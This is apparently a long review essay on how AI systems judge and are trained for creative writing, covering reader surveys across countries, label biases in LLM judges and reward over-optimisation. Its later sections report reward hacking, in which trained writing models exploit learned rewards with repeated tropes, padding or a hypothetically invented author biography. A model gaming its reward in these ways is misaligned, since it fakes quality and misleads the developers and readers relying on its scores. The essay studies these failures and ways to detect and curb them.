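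A news report, *Fanfic study challenges leading cultural evolution theory*, describes an analysis of a large fan fiction archive in which readers consistently chose familiar stories but enjoyed novel ones more. A system trained on what people click would then favor familiar stories more than one trained on how much they enjoyed what they read.

Martindale's theory and the poetry results are compatible until a new style arrives and taste changes direction. Under his theory, a model that had learned to favour dreamlike images late in one style would misjudge the early works of the next.

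### Dutch readers and 401 novels

*The Riddle of Literary Quality* (2023) describes how van Dalen-Oskam's team measured readers' standards in one country by surveying almost 14,000 Dutch readers about recent novels, some written in Dutch and others translated. The list contained 401 books, according to the book's companion site, *The Riddle* (2023). Readers rated literary quality and overall quality separately, each from 1 to 7, so they could say that they had loved a book without calling it literary.

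The respondents agreed more than the researchers had expected about which novels were literary. Van Cranenburgh, van Dalen-Oskam and van Zundert tried to predict the ratings from the texts in a 2019 paper, which is summarised on the project's website, The Riddle of Literary Quality. They found that word frequencies could explain most of what affected judgements of literariness, even in short passages. They also found genre and gender biases in both the ratings and the models.

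*The Riddle in PLOS One*, from The Riddle of Literary Quality, reports gender bias in a survey of Dutch readers, who did not consider novels by women to be of high literary quality. Corina Koolen wrote a doctoral thesis on the reasons, asking which genres women published in and whether their novels differed much from men's in style and subject. The survey also let people rate novels they had not read, and those ratings can only reflect a book's reputation or what people assume about its author and genre.

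A model trained on these ratings could learn such assumptions without seeing an author's name. If readers look down on romance, and women write most of it, then words common in romance will lower the predicted score. The model would then apply the Dutch ranking of genres in any country where people used it.

The survey covers readers in one country, and its models predict those readers' ratings. It therefore shows that readers within a country can have a fairly consistent idea of what is literary, but not whether readers elsewhere share it.

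### Persian texts with a borrowed rubric

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, studied 200 very short Persian texts on themes such as love and despair. People wrote half of them and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. Five graduate students, all native Persian speakers, scored each text from 1 to 3 on six qualities. Three (originality, fluency and elaboration) came from the Torrance tests, and the others were emotion, attractiveness and overall creativity.

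Seven language models then scored the same texts. On the human-written ones, their scores had an average correlation with the students' of 0.40 for originality but only 0.07 for attractiveness. The students disagreed a good deal about attractiveness, and their averaged scores had a reliability of about 0.4. That noise does not explain the 0.07 correlation, because a judge that perfectly captured what the students shared could still have reached about 0.63, the square root of 0.4.

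Modarres and colleagues replaced the LLM judges with simple measurements of the three Torrance qualities. For originality, they multiplied how unpredictable a text's words were by how far the text was from others on the same theme. For fluency, they counted clusters of related words, and for elaboration, they counted distinct words after removing very common ones. The correlations with the students' scores were 0.45 for originality, 0.46 for fluency and 0.67 for elaboration. The elaboration result may be partly due to length, since longer texts usually contain more distinct words.

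CLIN tests a different language more than a different standard of judgment. The students applied criteria derived from an American creativity test, including a definition of originality that penalises clichés. Classical Persian poets often reworked a shared stock of images, such as the nightingale and the rose, so a critic from that tradition might reward a fine variation that would score poorly under these criteria.

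The low correlation for attractiveness might mean that the models were applying a foreign taste, or equally that they are bad at judging the appeal of a single sentence in any language. English speakers' ratings of the same texts in translation would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would also have to keep the instructions constant, because paraphrasing them changed the LLM judges' rankings considerably. For fluency, scores before and after paraphrasing correlated at only 0.33.

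### Book descriptions for readers in four countries

In *GRAVITY*, Dey, Rosa and colleagues (2025) trained one model to rewrite book descriptions for particular readers. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers from each of four countries: the United States, Brazil, Japan and India. GPT-4o inferred each person's values from their reviews, using 150 statements based on surveys and theories of cultural differences, on topics such as the importance of leisure. The researchers added each person's favourite genres and estimated personality, turned each profile into about 1,000 preference pairs, and trained the model on the pairs from all 400 readers.

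The table compares this method with a simpler one whose training pairs used only age, gender and country. It gives the percentage of rewritten descriptions that the judge preferred to the original:

| Country | Age, gender and country only (%) | GRAVITY (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 79.5 | 80.75 |
| Brazil | 81.25 | 78.5 |
| Japan | 74.5 | 86.25 |
| India | 74.25 | 83.75 |

The seemingly impressive gains in Japan and India are based on judgments by GPT-4o, which simulated each reader. GPT-4o had also inferred the readers' values and written some of the training material. The gains may therefore show that the method suits GPT-4o's simulations of Japanese and Indian readers, and not necessarily real readers in those countries.

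Dey and colleagues also recruited 120 real people, 30 from each country, who preferred the new descriptions to the originals 86.7% of the time. That is much better evidence that people liked them. But the published figures combine the four countries, so they can't confirm that the method helped most in Japan and India.

GRAVITY assumes that readers' values differ and tries to appeal to those values, which goes further than changing the language. But a good description makes someone want to open a book, which is different from judging the book good. The researchers also did not test whether a description written for a Brazilian reader would have pleased a Japanese reader just as well.

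### Writing that drifts towards Western styles

AI can also change the writing that future standards are learned from. In an experiment published in 2025 by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics related to their own cultures, with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western in style and removed some of its cultural detail.

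This experiment measured what people wrote, so it does not show whether Indian readers liked the results less. It does suggest that if writers everywhere accept similar suggestions, a judge trained in one country may later appear to work well in another because the texts have become more alike.

A related loss can happen within a single community. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) had five fairly small open models write Harry Potter fan fiction. They represented each passage as a point in a space where similar passages lie close together, and counted a human passage as covered if a machine-written one fell within a set distance. The models covered 47% of the human passages on average, while an equally large sample of other human writing covered 89%.

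The models did worst on the least typical human writing. In one detailed comparison, they more often missed passages with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. This tests the range of what models write, not readers' standards of quality. But readers can't vote for kinds of story they are never shown, so a reward model trained on votes between model outputs would learn little about the missing kinds.

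### What a proper transfer test would need

A direct test would be to train a model on one community's verdicts and then test it on another's verdicts on the same works. If the works were different, the model could fail because the material was unfamiliar, as the Writing Quality reward model may have done on StoryRMB.

A test with British and Japanese readers could work as follows:

1. Choose recent stories from both countries and hide the authors' names.
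2. Have both groups compare the same pairs of stories, and repeat some pairs later to measure inconsistency.
3. Train one model on the British choices and another on the Japanese choices.
4. Test each model on new pairs, against both groups' choices.

Suppose the British model predicts the British majority's choice 75% of the time, and the two majorities agree on 80% of pairs. If the model's mistakes are equally common on the pairs where the groups agree and on those where they differ, its expected accuracy on the Japanese choices is

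a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − g)

where a is its accuracy on the British choices and g is the rate of agreement between the groups. This gives 0.60 + 0.05, or 65%. A result near 75% would suggest that the model had mostly learned what the two groups share, while a result well below 65% would suggest that it had mostly learned what is peculiar to British readers. A second British panel would show how much two groups disagree even without a cultural difference.

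Translation makes this harder, since a Japanese reader of the harbour story would also be judging the translator's sentences. Bilingual readers would avoid the problem, but their tastes may be shaped by both cultures. Having several people translate each story would at least show how much the translation affects readers' judgments.

To test whether standards carry over between periods, researchers would have to compare old reviews with later verdicts on the same books. They could not simply ask a modern language model to judge *Moby-Dick* as a critic would have in 1851, because its training data contain a century of praise for the novel. A model that uses only word frequencies, like the one for poetry, avoids this problem, as would a language model trained only on text from before the date in question.

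None of the studies of Dutch, Persian or Amazon readers runs this test on contemporary fiction. WritingPreferenceBench doesn't either, since its English and Chinese scores come from different texts. Underwood and Sellers come closest for older work, but they tested each period's verdicts on that period's own books. The Dutch survey could supply half the data for a modern version, because readers in other countries have also read many of its translated novels. Researchers could train a model on the Dutch ratings of those novels and test it on ratings from other readers, for example British ones.

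## How far politics, relatability and the author's identity decide the verdict

Readers in the same country and decade can still disagree about the harbour story for reasons that have little to do with its prose. The union organiser objects to how it treats the buyout, and the student likes it because she left a similar town. Either might reconsider after learning that the author used to work for the company that bought the harbour. A reward model usually receives only the text, so its score can reflect a story's politics and setting but not what a reader has lived through or who wrote it.

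### Politics and morality

Hume thought readers should overlook a poet's outdated beliefs about gods or nature, but not his morals. If a poem described vicious conduct without any sign of disapproval, he counted that as a real flaw in the poem.

In 1998 the philosopher Berys Gaut argued for a similar view. A work is meant to make its audience respond in certain ways, such as by admiring a character. If the response would be unethical, the audience has a reason to withhold it, and the work fails at something it was meant to do. The organiser could argue that the harbour story is meant to make readers mourn the harbour as if a storm had destroyed it, which excuses the buyers. She would consider this a defect in the story as well as an opinion she dislikes.

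Daniel Jacobson, another philosopher, objected that a cruel joke may be funny even if we shouldn't laugh at it. By the same reasoning, the editor can admit that the story's politics are evasive and still find it moving.

The effect of politics on readers' verdicts is hard to measure because voters rarely give reasons. In 2015, two groups called the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies campaigned over the Hugo Awards for science fiction, complaining that voters rewarded left-wing messages over entertaining stories. Their nominees filled every place in five categories, and voters gave no award in any of them. The voters may have disliked the nominees' politics, the organised campaign or the writing, and we can't tell which from the ballots.

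Political views may also be linked to taste in style. In 1973 the psychologist Glenn Wilson and colleagues reported that more conservative people liked complex paintings less. If something similar is true of prose, a reward model trained mostly on one political group's votes could learn that group's taste in sentences, even from stories with no political content.

Reward models can have political leanings. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT used reward models to score more than 13,000 pairs of short statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. Several publicly available models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, as did models the researchers had trained only to prefer true statements to false ones. The gap was especially large for labour unions, but small or reversed for taxes.

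A reward model with this leaning might favour the organiser's view of the buyout, although stories rarely state their politics as plainly as these statements did. Researchers could test this by writing two versions of the harbour story that differ only in whom they blame, then comparing the model's scores with ratings from readers whose politics are known.

### Relatability

In 2014 the American radio host Ira Glass saw a production of *King Lear* and complained on Twitter that Shakespeare was not relatable. Rebecca Mead replied in the *New Yorker* with "The Scourge of 'Relatability'". She objected to readers who expect a work to reflect their own experience and reject it if it does not. She did not object to readers identifying with characters, which she thought takes some effort.

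The literary scholar Rita Felski defends identification in *Hooked* (2020), arguing that people often identify with characters quite unlike themselves, and that recognising themselves in a book can change how they see themselves. Rudine Sims Bishop, a scholar of children's literature, compared books to mirrors and windows in 1990, and argued that children who never find themselves reflected in books learn that society does not value them. Readers who have always found people like themselves in books may find it easier to treat relatability as a vice.

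Demographic likeness between reader and character seems to matter less than one might expect. In two experiments published in 2018, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues made characters more or less similar to their readers and found no increase in identification. Relevant experience may matter more. In a 2004 study by Melanie Green, 152 people read a story about a gay man attending a reunion at his college fraternity. Those who had gay friends or relatives, or who knew about fraternities, became more absorbed in it.

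Relatability can also depend on when readers learn that a character differs from them. Geoff Kaufman and Lisa Libby (2012) found that heterosexual readers entered more fully into a gay character's experience when the story revealed his sexuality late rather than early.

These results suggest that the deckhand's knowledge of boats and the student's memory of leaving home would predict their reactions better than their age or sex. Gordon and colleagues similarly found that, for online comments, information about individual raters helped more than information about their groups. But a reader can be absorbed in a story without thinking it well written, and a pooled reward model trained on a single preference from each reader cannot separate absorption from perceived quality. If most of those readers had left small towns, the model would learn to treat stories about leaving small towns as better.

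### The same text with a different author's name

Researchers can measure the effect of authorship by showing people the same text with different labels. Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans did this in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. They used poems and stories written by ChatGPT and told some participants that a human had written them. Telling people about the AI lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Describing the AI in more human terms or presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce this drop.

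The individual experiments were less consistent than the average suggests. The paper's *Online Appendix* describes one with 2,755 participants in which the label lowered enjoyment but had no significant effect on ratings of creativity or quality. In another, the label lowered creativity and enjoyment ratings less when the characters were aliens.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for the AI label. They showed 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author line. This is consistent with the larger project's 6.2% penalty, which would be about 0.3 points here. With so few participants, the true difference between the human and AI labels could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

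The label had a far larger effect on how much work people thought the story had taken. Their typical estimate was 148 minutes for a human and 6 minutes for the AI. People who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, whichever label they saw. Berg and colleagues likewise found that perceived effort and authenticity could account statistically for much of the penalty. But readers may also assume that a story they enjoyed took longer to write, so this doesn't prove that the estimates changed their enjoyment.

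The same problem affects studies that ask readers to guess the author. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, readers on average liked the AI poems more than the human ones, but their ratings also depended on who they believed had written each poem. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) examines this link in Porter and Machery's poetry data, where 230 people who knew nothing about the authors rated each poem before guessing whether a human wrote it. If people credit humans with the poems they already like, the rating could cause the belief.

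### LLM judges and the human label

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, compared people with LLM judges on the same task. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. For 30 of these, they had GPT-4 write its own version. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which version matched the style better, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels:

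| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version (%) | LLM judges choosing GPT-4's version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 49.4 |
| Correct | 47.8 | 29.8 |
| Swapped | 61.5 | 64.1 |

The Bradley–Terry formula can separate the text from the label. Let t be the advantage of GPT-4's text over Queneau's, and b the advantage of carrying the human label. Then

P(choose GPT-4's version) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − b))) with correct labels

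P(choose GPT-4's version) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t + b))) with swapped labels

The two results give a text effect (t) of 0.19 and a label effect (b) of 0.28 for people, compared with −0.14 and 0.72 for the LLM judges. With b set to zero, the formula predicts that people would choose GPT-4's version 54.7% of the time and the judges 46.5%, fairly close to what both did without labels. A developer could therefore estimate the label's effect and subtract it. But t is an average over 30 styles, and the text may matter much more than the label for a particular style.

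The correct labels also named Queneau and GPT-4, so Queneau's fame could account for some of b. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, although only with the LLM judges. Other kinds of prestige can also influence LLM judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites a finding that they favour work labelled as an expert's over work labelled simply as human.

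One of Queneau's exercises must be written without the letter e. The published English translation follows this rule, but GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Swapping the authorship labels on the two versions raised the LLM judges' preference for GPT-4's version from 28.9% to 63.9%, and one judge praised it for leaving out every e. People's preference for it fell from 38.7% to 18.2%, though only about 30 people saw each set of labels.

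In a second study, 14 language models judged one another's versions against Queneau's. When Haverals and Martin swapped the labels, the judges changed their choice in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. The overall selection rates imply that about nine in ten of these changes favoured the text that had gained the human label, whereas random inconsistency would have split them about evenly.

The judges' explanations also often changed. When judges discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, their argument switched sides in about 30% of cases, compared with 9% when they discussed clarity. Written explanations therefore don't protect a judge from this bias.

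When a judge compares two drafts by the same writing model, a constant bias against AI lowers both scores equally and cancels out, but the bias can vary from text to text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes an earlier test in which Claude rated one text on chess 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini rated a different text 0.28 points lower under rivals' labels. That test used only four texts, but the follow-up used 90 machine-written ones and again found that the effect depended on the document. Developers can avoid most of this problem by removing author names, and filenames that reveal the author, before a judge sees the text.

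### Popularity and prizes

Readers may also know how many other people liked a work. Salganik, Dodds and Watts designed *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) to measure how this knowledge affects a song's success. They ran two experiments with the 48 songs and a total of 14,341 participants.

In each experiment, about 1,400 people could not see other people's choices. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people and could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, each world listed its most popular songs first.

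Downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among people choosing independently. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Watts, quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, cited a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another.

Each Reddit story goes through voting only once, and the site normally shows vote totals and places popular replies higher on the page. Fein and colleagues require the winning story to have been posted later, so it can't have won by having more time to collect votes, but it can still benefit from a few lucky early upvotes.

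Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey found that the Goodreads ratings of prize-winning books fell more sharply after the announcement than those of books that were nominated but lost (abstract in Social Science Space, 2014). They analysed thousands of reviews of 64 books that had won or been shortlisted for major awards between 2007 and 2011, matching each winner with a losing nominee for the same kind of prize.

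To find out why, Kovács and Sharkey used each reviewer's ratings of similar books to predict how much they would like the winners and losers. Before the announcement, the two groups had equal predicted ratings (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). Afterwards, the winners' predicted ratings were lower, because the prize had attracted readers who did not usually enjoy such books. The remaining fall in the winners' ratings disappeared once the researchers also accounted for the books' increased popularity, which may have put some readers off.

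A French study supports the explanation about readers. Lagios (2021), in *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination*, concludes that the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, leads people to buy books too far from their tastes. Another prize, which high-school students award from the same list of books, also increases sales but does not change how positive the reviews are, perhaps because the students' tastes are closer to the public's.

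Suppose 100 readers give a novel an average of 4.2 stars. It then wins a prize, and 300 new readers give it an average of 3.6. The overall average falls to 3.75, although nobody has changed their mind. A pooled model trained on the later average would score the novel lower. A personal reward model could instead predict different scores for the two groups of readers.

### The Commonwealth and Caine prize disputes

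The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize received 7,806 entries, according to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir's AI-suspected story 'The Serpent in the Grove'* (2026). The judges, who did not know the authors' names, chose five regional winners, and the British magazine *Granta* published the stories on 12 May. Readers soon alleged that AI had written "The Serpent in the Grove", the Caribbean winner by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classed the story as entirely AI-generated and flagged two other winners.

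Nazir denied using AI. He said that a chronic health condition makes it hard for him to work at a desk, so he dictates nearly all his writing into his phone.

The foundation that runs the prize interviewed all five winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June, its director-general announced that the foundation was satisfied no winner had used AI to write their story (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). The foundation did not use detection software, both because of concerns about the writers' consent and ownership and because it considered such software inconclusive on its own. Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June. *Granta* had already ended its partnership with the foundation, which later delayed opening the 2027 prize until January to review its rules.

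One judge, Sharma Taylor, had praised the story's "restraint and quiet authority". New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) criticised its wooden rhetoric and poor similes, and argued that the judges' taste was the real problem, whoever wrote the story. Friday Things' *The Problem With the Latest AI Literary Scandal Isn't Actually the AI* argued that critics were often treating unfamiliar phrases as signs of AI.

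These reversals resemble the LLM judges' explanations, but different people wrote the praise and the criticism, and they may have disagreed about the story from the start. Measuring the effect of the accusation would require ratings from the same readers before and after they heard it.

A similar dispute followed the Caine Prize for African Writing, which drew more than 400 submissions from 27 countries, according to BellaNaija's *Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza Wins the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing* (2026). The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won on 6 October for "The Blue Fighter", about a family that struggles after the father leaves his job to build fish tanks. Days later, *The Atlantic* reported that the AI detector Pangram had classed nearly all of the story as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's life.

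The prize's organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. Fleming's *African writing award probe finds 'no evidence' winning story was AI generated* reports that an independent forensic investigator also analysed the metadata of his drafts. On 11 November the organisers announced that a human had written the story and that the award would stand. Africanews' *Zimbabwean author cleared of using AI to write prize-winning story* (2026) reported on 22 November that the organisers considered the matter closed. They will now require AI declarations from shortlisted writers and from publishers submitting stories. Some commentators asked whether Black authors were unfairly facing such accusations.

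Both inquiries relied on drafts and interviews, which a reward model would not normally see. They also dealt with whether the stories were eligible, which is a separate question from whether they were good. A prize can keep the two questions apart by judging stories anonymously and checking authorship afterwards. Readers who value a story partly because it comes from the author's own life may not want to separate them.

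### Removing an influence or modelling it

When developers collect judgements, they can remove many outside influences by hiding authors' names, vote totals and prizes. For existing data, they can record these facts as separate inputs, estimate their effects as with b above, and set those effects to zero when scoring new work. Neither method removes the influence of politics or relatability, because these depend partly on what the text says.

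The alternative is to keep these facts in the model, so that the score depends on the text, the reader and what the reader knows about the author. A publisher forecasting sales would want to include an author's reputation, but a magazine using the same system to screen submissions from unknown writers probably would not.

A useful test is whether readers would defend an influence as a reason for their verdict. Few people would say that a song is better because three strangers downloaded it early. The organiser would defend her objection to the buyout, and removing it as bias would mean siding with the editor. Human authorship is a harder case, since some readers believe effort and experience are part of what they admire, while others might be embarrassed to learn that a label had changed their rating. Researchers could show people both of their verdicts on the same text and ask which one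 they stand by.

For politics, a developer using a simulated jury like Gordon and colleagues' would at least have to state how many jurors are organisers and how many are editors.

Rewarding human authorship creates a further problem if the reward is used to train a writing model, because the model could raise its score by inventing an author with a moving life story. Developers would have to take facts about authorship from records the model cannot change, and ignore what its text claims about who wrote it.

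## Whether diffuse targets limit training

A writing model that invents an author with a sad life to win over its judge is exploiting a difference between the reward and what readers want. Differences like this are one reason to expect training to work less well on stories than on mathematics. But people who say that a diffuse target limits training can mean four things:

- The target gives no usable signal, because nobody can say which story is better.
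- The signal is usable at first but breaks down when a model trains on it for long.
- The signal pulls every story towards one safe style.
- The real obstacle lies elsewhere, such as in what laboratories choose to reward or in how models explore.

More training is pointless if there is no signal, but a developer who knows that the signal fails late in training can stop early.

### Whether creative rewards contain a usable signal

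Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* that creativity is especially hard to train for because people do not always agree on what is creative. A stronger version of this claim is that reinforcement learning helps only where a program can check the answer. If so, a model would have nothing to learn when readers disagree about the harbour story.

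A single comparison contains little information, but training combines a great many. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model for 200 steps with 16 stories for each of 32 prompts at every step, or 102,400 stories in total. With that many stories, even a score only weakly related to quality can push the weights in a useful direction.

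The score can also be crude. Wei and colleagues trained a model to write better Chinese greetings with the help of a judge that scored each greeting only 0 or 1.

A model can always learn to score well with the judge it trains against, so the test is whether other judges also see an improvement. *Rubric Curriculum RL* used a language model to supply the reward, and human annotators also saw an improvement.

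*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test in which people compared completed sentences for creativity. One of the paper's trained models beat all four alternatives, including GPT-4o. The evidence is thin because each pair of models was compared only about 16 times (320 comparisons across 20 pairings).

These results show that creative rewards contain some signal. They don't show how much that signal can improve a model, because they compare trained models with other models instead of with the best human authors.

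### Why a learned reward breaks down

*Rubric Curriculum RL* reports one breakdown, in which the reward rose almost to its maximum while the stories began to repeat phrases. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the learned score lowers true quality.

Suppose a reward model has learned from LitBench's voters to give higher scores to stories that show the protagonist's thoughts. Adding a few thoughts to the harbour story could improve it and raise its score. After the writing model has made the useful additions, it can still raise the score by adding thoughts the story doesn't need, such as a reflection on every rope the woman touches.

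Researchers need a measure of true quality to see when this happens. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained other reward models on its labels, optimised language models to score well on those, and tracked the gold score.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for true quality as

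R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly errors take over. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example:

| Distance from the starting model (d) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 7.4 | 0.0 |
| 10.0 | −3.0 |

True quality peaks at about 37% of the distance at which the gain has fallen back to zero, whatever the values of a and b. The learned reward can keep rising over that whole distance.

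The usual precaution, a KL penalty, did not help much in the 2022 experiment. At a given distance, it raised the learned score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The 2024 paper found the same curve in methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

In the 2022 experiment, the gold model gave every text a definite score, so the target was not diffuse. Quality still fell because the learned reward was an imperfect copy of the gold one. Training can therefore lower quality even when readers don't disagree.

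A diffuse target makes the breakdown harder to detect and repair. A developer with a gold score can stop training when the score peaks, but readers of fiction may disagree about whether a model's latest stories are any worse.

### A model that wrote about galaxies

Baldo and colleagues found a clear case in story writing. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, on LitBench's prompts with LitBench's reward model as the only reward. As an outside check, they scored the model on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. They then repeated the training with their own method, Dynalize:

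| Training method | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward-model score over steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When the model was trained with the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model being trained also reasons before it writes, and the reward model never scored this reasoning. Even so, the share of the reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the forum the reward model's data came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

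The training algorithm may make such habits hard to lose. It compares each story's score with the average for the 16 stories written to the same prompt. If all 16 are set in a galactic empire, the setting raises every score equally, and the model gets no reward for trying anything else.

Dynalize looks for these habits during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent stories with their scores and can propose a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. Another model checks every story against the current list. The reward becomes

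reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Dynalize drops a penalty when the stories it samples no longer trigger that penalty. It delayed and reduced the decline in the benchmark score, which still fell a little from its peak. The method can penalise only habits that have already appeared. The benchmark's judge is also a language model, so human readers might think the stories peaked at a different point.

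Baldo and colleagues tried to improve the reward model in their other task, counselling conversations, by adding about 15,000 pairs aimed at the habits the counselling model had exploited. Accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. The counselling model then exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. A reward model's accuracy on existing texts is therefore a poor predictor of how long another model can safely train on it.

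Other habits are easier to spot, such as writing long answers or ending them with self-praise. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that ordinary reward models can favour both. A model trained on such a reward added explanations about seven times as long as those of a model trained with the paper's own method, in which a reward model compares texts in pairs.

### Whether models converge on one style

Lambert argues in *Why AI writing is mid* that developers optimise for the average user, and that averaging preferences suppresses quirks. Pairwise preference data may add to this effect because it doesn't record what readers think of a whole collection. A reader who prefers the story with a twist ending in each of ten pairs may not want to read ten stories with twists.

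Preference training could also favour techniques that impress at first sight. Metaphors that are striking but empty may win quick comparisons, yet irritate readers by the tenth story. Researchers can't detect this by comparing single passages, but they could have people read twenty stories by one model in random order and measure whether their ratings fall.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much models repeat themselves and one another. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 replies to each from more than 70 models. They represented each reply as a list of numbers and used these to score the similarity between replies, from close to 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

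In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures lack a fair comparison. The original study compared them with pairs of replies to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. But replies to the same request share a subject and a form even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8.

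Some of the effect remains. In the original data, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors used a river.

But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

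Yang and colleagues compare models with people, and their fan fiction results support the claim that models narrow the range. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choices more random, from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the average share of human passages covered from 40% to 53%. When the output of several models was pooled, each additional model added less coverage. The models were all fairly small, so the gap between models and people may differ for the largest ones.

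Jiang and colleagues also tested how well automatic scores match readers' judgments. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 replies and compared 500 pairs. Scores from reward models and LLM judges matched the average human rating less closely where people disagreed most.

We would expect this if a pooled reward model learns mainly from clear cases. But some of the drop would occur even with a perfect model of average taste, because replies that divide people tend to have middling averages, which leaves fewer differences to predict.

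### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of variety to the raters. They argue that people prefer familiar text because it is easier to process, and they write the reward as

r = r_true + α log P_base(text)

Here r_true is the text's real quality, P_base is its probability under a model that has had only pretraining, and α is the strength of the bias. If β is the weight on the KL penalty, the best possible trained model satisfies

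P_trained(text) ∝ P_base(text)^γ × exp(r_true / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose three openings for the harbour story are equally good, and the pretrained model produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, γ is 4. Raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 87%, 11% and 2%. The bias makes the first opening dominate although it is no better than the others.

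To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of chatbot replies with equal ratings for correctness, and looked at which reply people had rated more helpful. They got 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct replies can still differ in quality. A clear reply may be both more probable and more helpful, which would look like a bias towards typical text.

The estimate also doesn't match the formula, because it uses log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. If the bias works per token, the exponent for a text of N tokens becomes 1 + α/(Nβ). With the values above, that is 1.006 for a 500-token story, which would change the probabilities very little. The theory is therefore more convincing for a one-line joke than for a story.

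Narrowing also happens when the target is exact. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on making models' answers more varied, notes that models trained on checkable problems repeat the same solution patterns, which limits the benefit of sampling more answers. A reward that scores each answer separately doesn't measure how varied the whole set is. The lack of variety may matter less in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough, than for a magazine that needs twelve different stories.

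### Remedies for lost variety

The simplest remedies change only the prompt. In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for, say, five stories with a probability for each, instead of one story. *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with an ordinary prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers, and sometimes worse, so the probabilities may not be what increases diversity.

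Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors written in the role of a poet known for startling images. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and more replies had no identifiable idea.

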